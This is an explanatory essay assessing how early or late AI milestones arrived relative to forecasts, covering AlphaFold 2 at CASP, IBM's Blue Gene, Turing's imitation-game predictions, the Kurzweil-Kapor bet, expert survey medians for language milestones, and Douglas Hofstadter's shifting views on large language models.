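Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction programs every two years in the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers publish the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just measured or are still measuring, so contestants can't look up the answers. About 100 groups entered in 2020, according to CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment* (2020), and independent assessors compared their predictions with the measured shapes.

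The main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. As VIB, a Belgian life-sciences institute, defines it, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as closely as possible and check one carbon atom in each amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an atom is one or two ångströms wide), and average the four percentages:

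GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) ÷ 4

For example, if the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who designs prediction programs, gives a rough guide in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). A random guess scores about 20, a prediction with roughly the right overall shape scores 50, and one with the details right scores more than 90. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a prediction that scores about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

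The table gives the best scores on the hardest proteins, which don't resemble any known structure. The 2016 and 2018 scores come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) and the blogger automatic-ally's *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018).

| Contest | Best score on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| About 2002 to 2012 | Almost no improvement |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | About 58 (AlphaFold) |
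| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

AlphaFold 2's better-known score of 92.4 is its median for all the proteins, including easier ones, so comparing it with the 58 from 2018 exaggerates the improvement. The improvement was still very large. AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best for about a third. The organisers also calculated that the 2020 proteins were harder than those in the previous few contests.

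The date of the milestone is in little doubt. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych and Moult, 2025) still credits AlphaFold 2 with largely solving the structure of single protein chains in 2020. The contest continues with harder tasks, such as predicting how several proteins fit together. A Chinese team won several categories in Rome in 2026 (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*).

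### What changed between the two programs

Both programs relied on evidence from evolution. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids tend to change together between versions, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. From about 2011, academic groups used these paired changes to predict which amino acids touch, and in 2016 Jinbo Xu's group improved the predictions with deep learning.

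The first AlphaFold predicted distances as well as contacts, as Senior, Evans and colleagues describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. For each pair of amino acids, a neural network estimated the probabilities of a range of distances. A separate procedure then adjusted the chain's shape to fit those estimates. Xu had independently thought of predicting distances, so AlphaFold's approach was close to what the rest of the field was doing.

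AlphaFold 2 differed in two main ways. Earlier programs had reduced the related sequences to statistics about which pairs changed together, which threw away information. AlphaFold 2's network took in the sequences themselves and went over them repeatedly, using its latest estimate of the structure to give more weight to the most useful ones. The network also produced the final shape, so DeepMind could train the whole system to make that shape accurate. In the first version, DeepMind had trained the network only to predict distances accurately, and predicted distances can contradict each other so that no shape fits them all.

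Training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, a lot for a university but modest for a large AI company. Spending on computers is therefore a weaker explanation here than for Go.

### "Decades before"

DeepMind's announcement quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then President of the Royal Society, as saying that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He knew many structural biologists, but he didn't name anyone. He also didn't give a forecast date, so we can't calculate a signed error from his remark. The words "would have predicted" suggest that he was guessing what people would have said if asked. DeepMind also chose which reactions to publish.

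AlQuraishi's commentaries are more useful because he wrote one after each contest. In December 2018, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he estimated that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 times the usual progress between contests. He wrote that if this pace continued, the average score might reach about 85 in four years, and one could then call the prediction of overall shape solved. AlphaFold 2 did this in two years, so the signed error is 2020 − 2022 = −2 years.

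Like Todd with his AI benchmarks, AlQuraishi had seen progress speed up but was not confident that the pace would continue. He saw no real reason to expect it to without new ideas, and thought some people had left the 2018 contest too optimistic, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". His median date may therefore have been later than 2022.

In December 2020 he said that in 2018 he had also expected most proteins not to score above 90 until the late 2020s, though he had not written this down at the time. If that means 2028, the signed error is −8 years. His memory is believable, because he wrote in 2018 that the field was much further from a solution on a stricter score. Even so, this error is four times as large as the error in his published forecast, mostly because the forecast he remembered was about a harder milestone.

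When AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. He was astonished to learn that it was 92.4, and wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

Other forecasts from the time add little. The blogger automatic-ally, working from AlQuraishi's post, thought the score needed only about two more gains as large as AlphaFold's to reach 100. In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* estimated that reaching 85 would take about four more years at AlphaFold's pace. This probably repeats AlQuraishi's forecast, which is nearly the same.

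AlphaFold 2 was therefore less than a decade early, even compared with what one insider remembers expecting. Some of the people Ramakrishnan had in mind may have been thinking of a harder problem, such as predicting a protein's shape without using related sequences. AlQuraishi wrote in 2018 that this could be 20 years away, and AlphaFold 2 still used related sequences.

### What the trend implied

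If AlphaFold's 18-point gain in 2018 was 1.8 times the recent average, the two previous contests brought an average gain of about 10 points. Almost all of that improvement came in 2016, when scores rose about as much as they did in 2018. The next table extends these trends to the 87 points that AlphaFold 2 scored, to show what someone could reasonably have expected.

| Forecast made after | Gain assumed per contest | First contest to reach 87 | Signed error, in years |
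|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None, as in the previous decade | Never | None |
| 2016 | 10 points, the recent average | 2026 | −6 |
| 2016 or 2018 | 18 points, the latest gain | 2022 | −2 |

These dates are rough because each contest uses different proteins, but they may explain why Ramakrishnan and AlQuraishi had such different impressions. A biologist who formed an opinion during the flat decade had no reason to expect a solution at all, while someone who had followed the contests since 2014 could have expected one in the 2020s.

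The runner-up in 2020 scored about 62 on the hardest proteins, close to the 60 that the slower trend implied. AlQuraishi also thought his 2018 forecast would have been about right for everyone except DeepMind. As with Go, one company was responsible for most of the surprise, but this time it had already entered the field when AlQuraishi made his forecast.

### Blue Gene and the forecasts that ran late

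Twenty years before AlphaFold 2, some people expected a solution much sooner. In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million on a supercomputer called Blue Gene, whose first job would be to model how proteins fold. According to a Reuters report that Clark (1999) forwarded in *Blue Gene*, IBM would install the machine in four to five years and then take up to another year to fold "300 to 600 sequences". This probably meant a chain of 300 to 600 amino acids, since the project was to start with a chain of 50. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) and Peterson's *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (1999) reported the same five-year timetable for the computer.

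Soon afterwards, a slide in Ohio University's lecture *Protein structure prediction* described IBM's planned machine as "just powerful enough for the task if no unexpected complications arise". This is a clear example of the inside view. IBM's schedule pointed to about 2005, but prediction scores hardly improved until the 2010s.

If we treat 2005 as a forecast for structure prediction, the signed error is +15 years. This favors the view that AI outcomes run late, because IBM had promised only to run a large simulation, which is easier than accurately predicting the shapes of new proteins. The date also came from the project schedule of a company that sold computers. An article about the planned Blue Gene in Physics World reported that breakthroughs had already failed to keep pace with expectations and named protein folding as a major hurdle.

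### Why surprise is easier to find than disappointment

When a milestone arrives early, journalists can ask experts that day how surprised they are. No similar event prompts those questions when a milestone is late. IBM had hoped to be simulating protein folding by 2005, for example, but no press release announced in 2006 that the problem was still unsolved. A collection of experts' reactions to milestones will therefore contain many remarks like Ramakrishnan's and very few from people who had expected a solution by 2005, even if experts' predicted dates are too late as often as too early.

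Publicity also affects which advances people remember. AlQuraishi noted that the 2016 gain made few if any headlines, although it was about as large as AlphaFold's in 2018 and arguably harder. Anyone who learned about the field from the news would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden leap by DeepMind.

Hindsight can make an outcome seem more predictable than it was. After the 2020 contest, people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as a correct prediction. He replied that it was not correct, because he had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022 and AlphaFold 2 had achieved 1.6 two years earlier.

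Forecasts made after the result have the same problem. In December 2021 Metaculus opened the question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). Users gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win in 2022, and none did. Their confidence shows how much AlphaFold 2 had impressed them, but we can't infer from it what they would have predicted in 2017.

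### How much weight the case keeps

Apart from the testimony, the evidence that AlphaFold 2 was early consists of one specialist's conditional forecast, which gave a date two years too late, and trends that pointed to dates two to six years too late. This evidence supports the claim that AlphaFold 2 beat reasonable expectations by a few years, but not by "decades". The answer also depends on when the forecast was made, as IBM's schedule shows.

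The difference matters when people average protein folding with other milestones. Suppose nine others each came two years late. If we count AlphaFold 2 as 20 years early, based on Ramakrishnan's remark, the mean signed error is (18 − 20) ÷ 10 = −0.2 years, and the lateness bias disappears. If we count it as two years early, based on AlQuraishi's published forecast, the mean is (18 − 2) ÷ 10 = +1.6 years, and the bias remains.

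## Forecasts of fluent machine language before GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Whether fluent machine language came early is easier to judge than whether protein folding did, because people predicted dates for it beforehand. Alan Turing gave a date in 1950. In 2016, 2019 and 2022, AI researchers gave dates for a set of language milestones. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several plausible paragraphs on a given theme. The much larger GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

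### Turing's two forecasts

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and has to work out which is the person. The interrogator can ask anything, and the computer can use any trick to mislead, such as pausing and then getting a sum wrong.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that by about 2000, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than ..." of picking out the person after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000 the claim that machines think was still disputed, and many people dispute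 it today.

The 30% was a prediction, not a pass mark. Jack Copeland explains in an introduction to Turing's paper that Turing's standard for success was that interrogators should choose wrongly as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test by around 2000. Turing said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years", which means 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

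### Machines that fooled interrogators

In June 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London that it was human. Proudfoot and many others denied that it had passed the Turing test. But Turing's 1950 forecast didn't require a pass, and in the broadcast he said the computer was "permitted all sorts of tricks". If this one event counts, the signed error is 2014 − 2000 = +14 years.

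*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as the interrogator and as the person trying to prove they were human. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was the person. Jones and Bergen told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

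| System | Taken for the person, all games | By undergraduates | By online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, in character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in character as the human much more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. The two models that played a character beat Turing's 30% with both groups. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which makes the signed error about +25 years. It might be +23, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and an earlier study found that people judged it human 54% of the time. That study used an easier version of the test, with only one conversation to judge.

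ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, almost reached Turing's 30% threshold. Online participants took it for the person in 20 of 73 games (27%). With so few games, its true rate could easily be above 30%. If it is, and interrogators in the 1960s would have done no better, a machine met the literal terms of Turing's forecast decades early. But the undergraduates were harder to fool, and nobody knows which group is closer to the average interrogator Turing had in mind. Unlike protein structure prediction, the Turing test also has no regular series of results from which to date the milestone. Researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge.

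The 1952 forecast is harder to score. If these short tests count as a machine having a chance with no questions barred, the outcome came at least 27 years early. The interrogators could ask anything, but they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions. They also identified LLaMa more accurately in longer games, so a longer test with expert questioners would probably be harder for a machine to pass. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could still pass as human when Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games.

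### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

A much longer test will decide a bet from 2002. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Turing hadn't specified who the judges should be, so the two men agreed on detailed rules, which Kurzweil (2002) describes in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges will each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A full session consists of at least three trials.

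When Goostman made the news, Kurzweil found the program lacking and didn't claim that he had been proved right. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

The bet is still open. Metaculus users give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on a question set up by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Their median date for an AI passing a similar test, which is long and adversarial, is May 2029. Kurzweil gave a latest date, not a median, so even a win in 2029 would suggest that the outcome came later than he thought most likely. His reasoning may also prove less accurate than his date, as Hsu's did with Go. Kurzweil expected engineers to build such an AI by working out how the human brain functions, whereas today's language models learned from enormous amounts of text.

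A computer might already be able to pass the bet's Turing test. The rules let Kurzweil call for a test before 2029, but he would have to pay for it or raise the money. Someone may therefore win the bet some time after a machine could first have passed.

### Six language milestones

The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast more practical uses of language. The table compares their forecasts with those of the 2022 respondents and with the years when Alexander thought AI had reached each milestone. It has two sets of medians for 2016 because Grace and colleagues pooled two styles of question and Alexander did not.

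| Milestone | 2016 median, pooled | 2016 median, Alexander | 2022 median | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Transcribing speech | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Translation, as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Not yet in 2023 |
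| Bestselling novel or short story | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet in 2023 |

The **essay** milestone required writing on a question such as how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution, well enough to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander's table dates this to 2023, but he says elsewhere in the article that AI started writing such essays in 2022. It may have been possible even earlier. In June 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress* listed essays among the tasks that existing models might already manage, though its authors knew of nobody who had tested them. The signed error could be anywhere from zero, using Alexander's median and date, to about −5 years, using the pooled median and a date of 2021.

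One milestone in the survey was answering open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when you turn on the microwave. Alexander credits ChatGPT with this milestone, which gives an error of −4 years. But the survey required the system to find answers on the internet and for those answers to be better than an expert's. The first version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web, so a strict grader would choose a later year, which would make the error smaller.

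The transcription milestone required a system to transcribe speech in various accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person does. Alexander graded it twice and reached different conclusions about whether AI did this in 2022. If it did, the milestone arrived two years before the pooled median and four years before Alexander's.

Alexander counted translation as late because he used a median forecast of 2023. By the pooled median of 2024, it wasn't due yet. AI had to match someone who speaks both languages but has no skill as a translator, for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech and Arabic. Today's models almost certainly meet this standard. If models first met it in 2023 or 2024, the forecast was about right.

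AI wrote simple Python programs in 2021, three years before the pooled median forecast and five years before Alexander's. But the respondents may have had something harder in mind, because the survey described a system that works out the code for sorting from a few examples of lists being sorted. Language models had been trained on many copies of the standard sorting programs.

The survey asked when AI could write a novel or short story "good enough" to make the *New York Times* bestseller list, which is difficult to judge because sales also depend on things other than quality, such as the author's fame. The median forecast from the 2016 answers is 2046, 2049 or 2059, depending on how one combines them. None of those dates has passed, so the outcome can't yet count as late.

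### How the dates moved

The 2059 date comes from *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reanalysed the 2016 answers to compare them with a new survey of 296 researchers. Most of the new respondents answered in September and October 2019, several months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Their median date for an AI-written bestseller was 2034, about 25 years sooner. The change in opinion may have been larger, because the new survey asked when AI would publicly achieve the milestone, while the old one asked when it would be feasible.

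The survey doesn't show that GPT-2 changed researchers' minds. The survey paper suggests advances in transformers, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, as an explanation, but the model it cites is Google's BERT, from 2018. Neither model explains why the forecast date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier, since neither was any good at mathematics. The change in the bestseller date wasn't statistically significant, because each milestone had only about 37 forecasts.

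The 2019 survey's respondents were also mostly new. Some had taken part in 2016, and their forecasts for the milestones as a whole hadn't changed significantly. Those among them who named years for given probabilities gave, if anything, later dates than before. The shift to 2034 may therefore reflect the change in respondents rather than anything learned from GPT-2.

By the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3's release, the median forecast for when AI would write a bestseller had moved only slightly, to 2032. Forecasts for some easier language milestones were later than in 2016, even though the systems had improved greatly. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to beat experts at simple factual questions by 2021, but those in 2022 said 2026 or 2027.

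ChatGPT came out a few months later and, by Alexander's count, reached five of the survey's milestones at once.

| Milestone ChatGPT reached in 2022 | Signed error, 2016 median | Signed error, 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | +1 | −4.5 |
| Open-ended factual questions | −4 | −5 |
| Questions with no settled answer | −4 | −10 |
| Explaining moves in a game | −4 | −9 |
| Learning to sort long lists of numbers | +1 | −5 |
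| Average | −2 | −6.7 |

The 2022 respondents had seen six more years of progress, but their forecasts were worse on all five. A habit like Platt's law would produce this pattern, which doesn't look like the result of a careful but slightly too cautious reading of GPT-3.

### Who expected it

Some people expected language models to keep improving, mainly because they expected bigger models to be better. Turing had an early version of this idea. He thought people had a low opinion of machines partly because the machines they had seen had "very small storage capacity". He also suggested building a simple program that could learn like a child, instead of writing out everything an adult knows.

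By 2000, home computers could store the 10⁹ binary digits Turing had asked for, so the hardware arrived on time. But the methods that eventually worked needed more storage. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times Turing's figure.

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI put the argument for bigger models into numbers. They measured how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, a quantity called the loss, and found that it fell smoothly as models grew. With enough data and computing power, the relationship was roughly

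loss ∝ *N*^−0.076

where *N* is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, which is a fall of 16%. OpenAI then built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

The formula was a good forecast of loss, but nobody knew what loss a model would need to write a decent history essay. Someone could accept the formula completely and still have no median date for that or any other milestone in the survey.

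GPT-3's developers were also cautious. Although they reported that people trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, they wrote that it repeated and contradicted itself in longer passages, and that making such models bigger might eventually stop helping. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2020 that there was far too much hype about it. The best-known critics, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, argued that its fluency hid a lack of understanding. In contrast, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that year that still larger models would gain new abilities and that most researchers were ignoring the evidence. Larger models have since gained new abilities, as Branwen expected, though he was predicting a trend rather than particular dates.

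Other specialists doubted that increasing model size would be enough. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, quotes the researchers who introduced the MATH benchmark in January 2021. They found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and thought that substantial progress would also need better algorithms. Minerva achieved much higher accuracy within eighteen months, but Google had trained it on mathematical text, so the result doesn't show that size alone was enough.

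Forecasters who believed that scaling up models would improve them also had to predict how much companies would spend on it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Some argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for years and that companies were cutting back. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. As with Go, forecasters had underestimated the resources a company would commit.

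### Why ChatGPT felt sudden

Fluent machine language came at least 14 years later than Turing forecast in 1950, unless ELIZA or a similar program had already met his forecast. It arrived close to the 2016 median forecasts for answering simple factual questions and, by Alexander's figures, for writing essays. It came several years earlier than the 2022 median forecasts. People who call it early are usually remembering their own surprise rather than any of these forecasts.

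Most people who were surprised by ChatGPT had never forecast a date for fluent machine language. Alexander admits that in 2016 he wouldn't have predicted AI essays by 2023, and he doubts that most journalists, technology executives or history teachers would have either. Their expectations probably came from the chatbots and voice assistants they had used, which were poor at conversation. Researchers had already seen GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI at first required people to apply for access to GPT-3, but anyone could try ChatGPT for free, so members of the public could encounter several years of progress at once.

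The five milestones that ChatGPT reached also arrived together, although their median forecasts in the 2016 survey ranged from 2021 to 2026. A reader of that survey might have expected machines to acquire the skills one at a time over five years. Even someone whose dates were right on average would have been surprised to see a single program do all five.

Researchers who had followed the field closely were surprised too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he "and many others" had been surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. Many academics privately told Cotra much the same, including some who had already used ChatGPT and were then surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason. Their surprise is good evidence that they had expected slower progress. But like Ramakrishnan's remark about AlphaFold, these statements came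 after the event and didn't include the date by which the speakers had expected it.

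## Hofstadter's reaction to large language models in 2023

Language models also surprised Douglas Hofstadter, who proposed Hofstadter's law. In June 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in the *Doug Hofstadter* episode of her podcast, that progress in AI had "completely caught me off guard". He had been worrying about AI since the 1990s, and he has gone back and forth on whether today's systems think, though people sometimes treat the remark as a sudden conversion or as an admission that his law is wrong.

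### Chess and Chopin

Hofstadter considers the brain a physical machine, so he saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't do what a brain does. He doubted only that this would happen soon or by simple means. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

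In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis considered this prediction disproved after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996. The machine could already beat almost anyone at chess, but it couldn't have said what checkmate is. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the rematch the next year.

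Hofstadter at first took the defeat calmly. He wrote that it only showed that chess was more mechanical than people had realised, and that he didn't expect full human intelligence to come from anything with an architecture far simpler than a brain's.

Music upset him much more. In 1979 he had predicted that a program would one day write beautiful music, but not soon. He later told Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of his, that he would have staked his life on that part of the book. In the 1990s he came across Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by the composer David Cope that wrote pieces in the style of famous composers. Hofstadter played one of its imitation Chopin mazurkas on his piano and felt "deeply troubled". He also tested the program on an audience at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. A pianist played a little-known Chopin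 mazurka and one by the program, and many of the music faculty thought the program's piece was the real Chopin.

### Private fears and public criticism

In about 1993 Hofstadter wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether machines that might succeed humans would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, as he recalled in the interview *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025). He also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

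Hofstadter could still sound unimpressed in interviews. In a 2013 magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responded to Deep Blue's chess with "so what?" because it revealed nothing about how people play.

In May 2014, Hofstadter told a group of about 20 Google AI engineers, "I am terrified." Several of them had gone into AI because of his book. Mitchell, who went with him, describes the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She writes that until recently he had thought human-level AI had no chance of arriving in his lifetime or even his children's. He was still very sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of machines that rapidly improve themselves, but he worried that Kurzweil might be right and that nobody would notice until it had happened.

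According to Mitchell, Hofstadter feared how easy intelligent machines might be to build more than what they might do. He worried that if a small chip could produce music as good as Chopin's, the qualities he valued most in people might be no more than a "bag of tricks".

Hofstadter's next well-known comments on AI came in January 2018, when he criticized Google Translate in an essay in The Atlantic. One of his tests, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018), was a remark about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French, the words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a word-for-word translation loses the distinction. Hofstadter concluded that the program lacked understanding. According to Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), his complaint was essentially that the program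 didn't translate as well as he did. This was a high standard, since he had spent a year translating Pushkin's novel *Eugene Onegin* into English verse.

In 2022 he made a similar case against GPT-3 in an Economist article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked it absurd questions, and it had answered them seriously, giving the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt. He called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. These weaknesses may not have lasted long, since a reader who tried some of the questions on GPT-4 the next year reported that it got them right.

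Hofstadter also expressed surprise at AI's progress in the essay, which he wrote several months before ChatGPT came out. He said he had never expected to see fluent machine prose, self-driving cars or accurate protein prediction in his lifetime. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to this because his record of predicting the future was unimpressive.

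### Three statements in a fortnight

In the interview with Kim, released at the end of June 2023, Hofstadter said he used to think it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" existed, but he now thought AI might soon eclipse humanity. Asked what "soon" meant, he said part of him thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

Hofstadter also explained why he had begun to think the systems were thinking. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words together into grammatical sentences. Its words meant nothing because they didn't correspond to anything. He argued that words have meaning when a system uses them in a way that consistently tracks things in the world, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this a great deal. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He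 knew that the systems still made silly mistakes, such as ChatGPT's recent attempt to prove that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails for *n* = 1. But he thought such mistakes were becoming rarer.

Little more than a week later he published a much more dismissive essay in The Atlantic. A reader had sent him GPT-4's account, written as if by Hofstadter, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called it "a travesty from top to bottom" and compared a chatbot's voice unfavourably with that of a "thinking, living human being". *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him describing such models as "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

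Hofstadter described the models as a threat in both the essay and the interview. Some of his other claims are also compatible, since a system can think and still write a bad imitation of a particular person. But the two conflict on what understanding requires. In the interview, he treated it as enough for a system's words to track the world. In the essay, he objected that these systems had no experience of the world outside text, and described a chatbot as "chatting randomly away", much like his program from the 1960s.

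Hofstadter doesn't seem to have changed his mind when he wrote the essay. David Brooks, a columnist for *The New York Times*, had come across the interview and phoned him about it. In Brooks's column of 13 July, Hofstadter said that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". He had long argued that intelligence is the ability to find the essence of a situation, usually by analogy, as when someone hears an excuse and thinks of sour grapes. He told Brooks that AI couldn't do this reliably two years earlier but was now doing it all the time, and that people would soon have to grant it "some degree of consciousness". Brooks replied that chatbots were only piggybacking on human thought, but admitted he believed this much less firmly than he had the week before.

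### What he changed his mind about

Hofstadter's expected date has moved earlier. In June 2025 he told Horgan that he couldn't give a time frame, but he wondered whether to change his essay's title again, this time to 2033. The date in the first title was 500 years away, the second was a little under 100, and the third would be eight. Under Platt's law the distance would have stayed the same. The largest change came in the 1990s, when he moved the date 400 years earlier, long before anyone had built a large language model. These titles aren't forecasts, though, and he probably chose the first two partly because they were a round number of centuries away.

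It is harder to tell how much his predicted dates changed between 2022 and 2023, because the "decades" in The Economist referred to machine consciousness, while the "five years" and "20 years" in the interview referred to AI surpassing people. He could have held both views at once.

His opinion of how complex minds are has changed too, and here language models seem to have mattered most. In 2014 he feared that minds might be simple to copy, but in 2023 he told Kim that the human mind was perhaps "not so mysterious" as he had imagined when he wrote his books. He couldn't understand how deep thinking came from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. By late 2025 he seemed to regret having asked how creativity works. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (Somers, 2025), he says he wanted to know when he was younger, but "now I want it to remain a mystery".

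*LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026) gives another reason to think that intelligence is simpler than Hofstadter's books suggested. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was one of many readers who concluded from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the secret of intelligence had a lot to do with self-reference. He writes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in anything about self-reference. This doesn't settle Hofstadter's 2022 claim that a system would need to know itself as well as a person does to be conscious.

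Hofstadter hasn't decided whether the models think. In July 2025 Marcus published, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar emails, full of chatbots' remarks about recursion and awakening, and found nothing in this one that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". Four months later Somers quoted him as saying that the models could be said to think, "just in a somewhat alien way". The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because the letter was about one kind of text and the later remark was about what the systems can do in general.

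### How much his surprise counts for

We can't calculate a signed error for Hofstadter, because he never published a median date for human-level AI. In 2023 he recalled having once believed it was "hundreds of years" away. His memory is more trustworthy than most, since it fits both the essay title from about 1993 and Mitchell's account. But even if we take it to mean 200 years from 1979, we would still have to decide whether AI has already produced something "even remotely like a human mind". If GPT-4 counts, the signed error is 2023 − 2179 = −156 years. If it doesn't, the forecast is still open. Hofstadter supported both answers within the same fortnight. His newer guesses of five and 20 years, which give 2028 and 2043, can't be graded yet either.

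Hofstadter is also only one person, and commentators quote him because he is famous and his change of mind was dramatic. Other sceptics have reacted differently. Mitchell thought in 2014 that general human-level AI wouldn't arrive within a century, and she has been much less alarmed than Hofstadter by what has happened since.

Hofstadter's own example of his law was the date of a machine chess champion, which suggests that the law covers forecasts of when a technology will arrive. If it covered only tasks that people plan to do themselves, his surprise wouldn't contradict it, because he wasn't building GPT-4. The law gives bad advice for forecasts like his, because applying it to "hundreds of years" would have produced an even later date.

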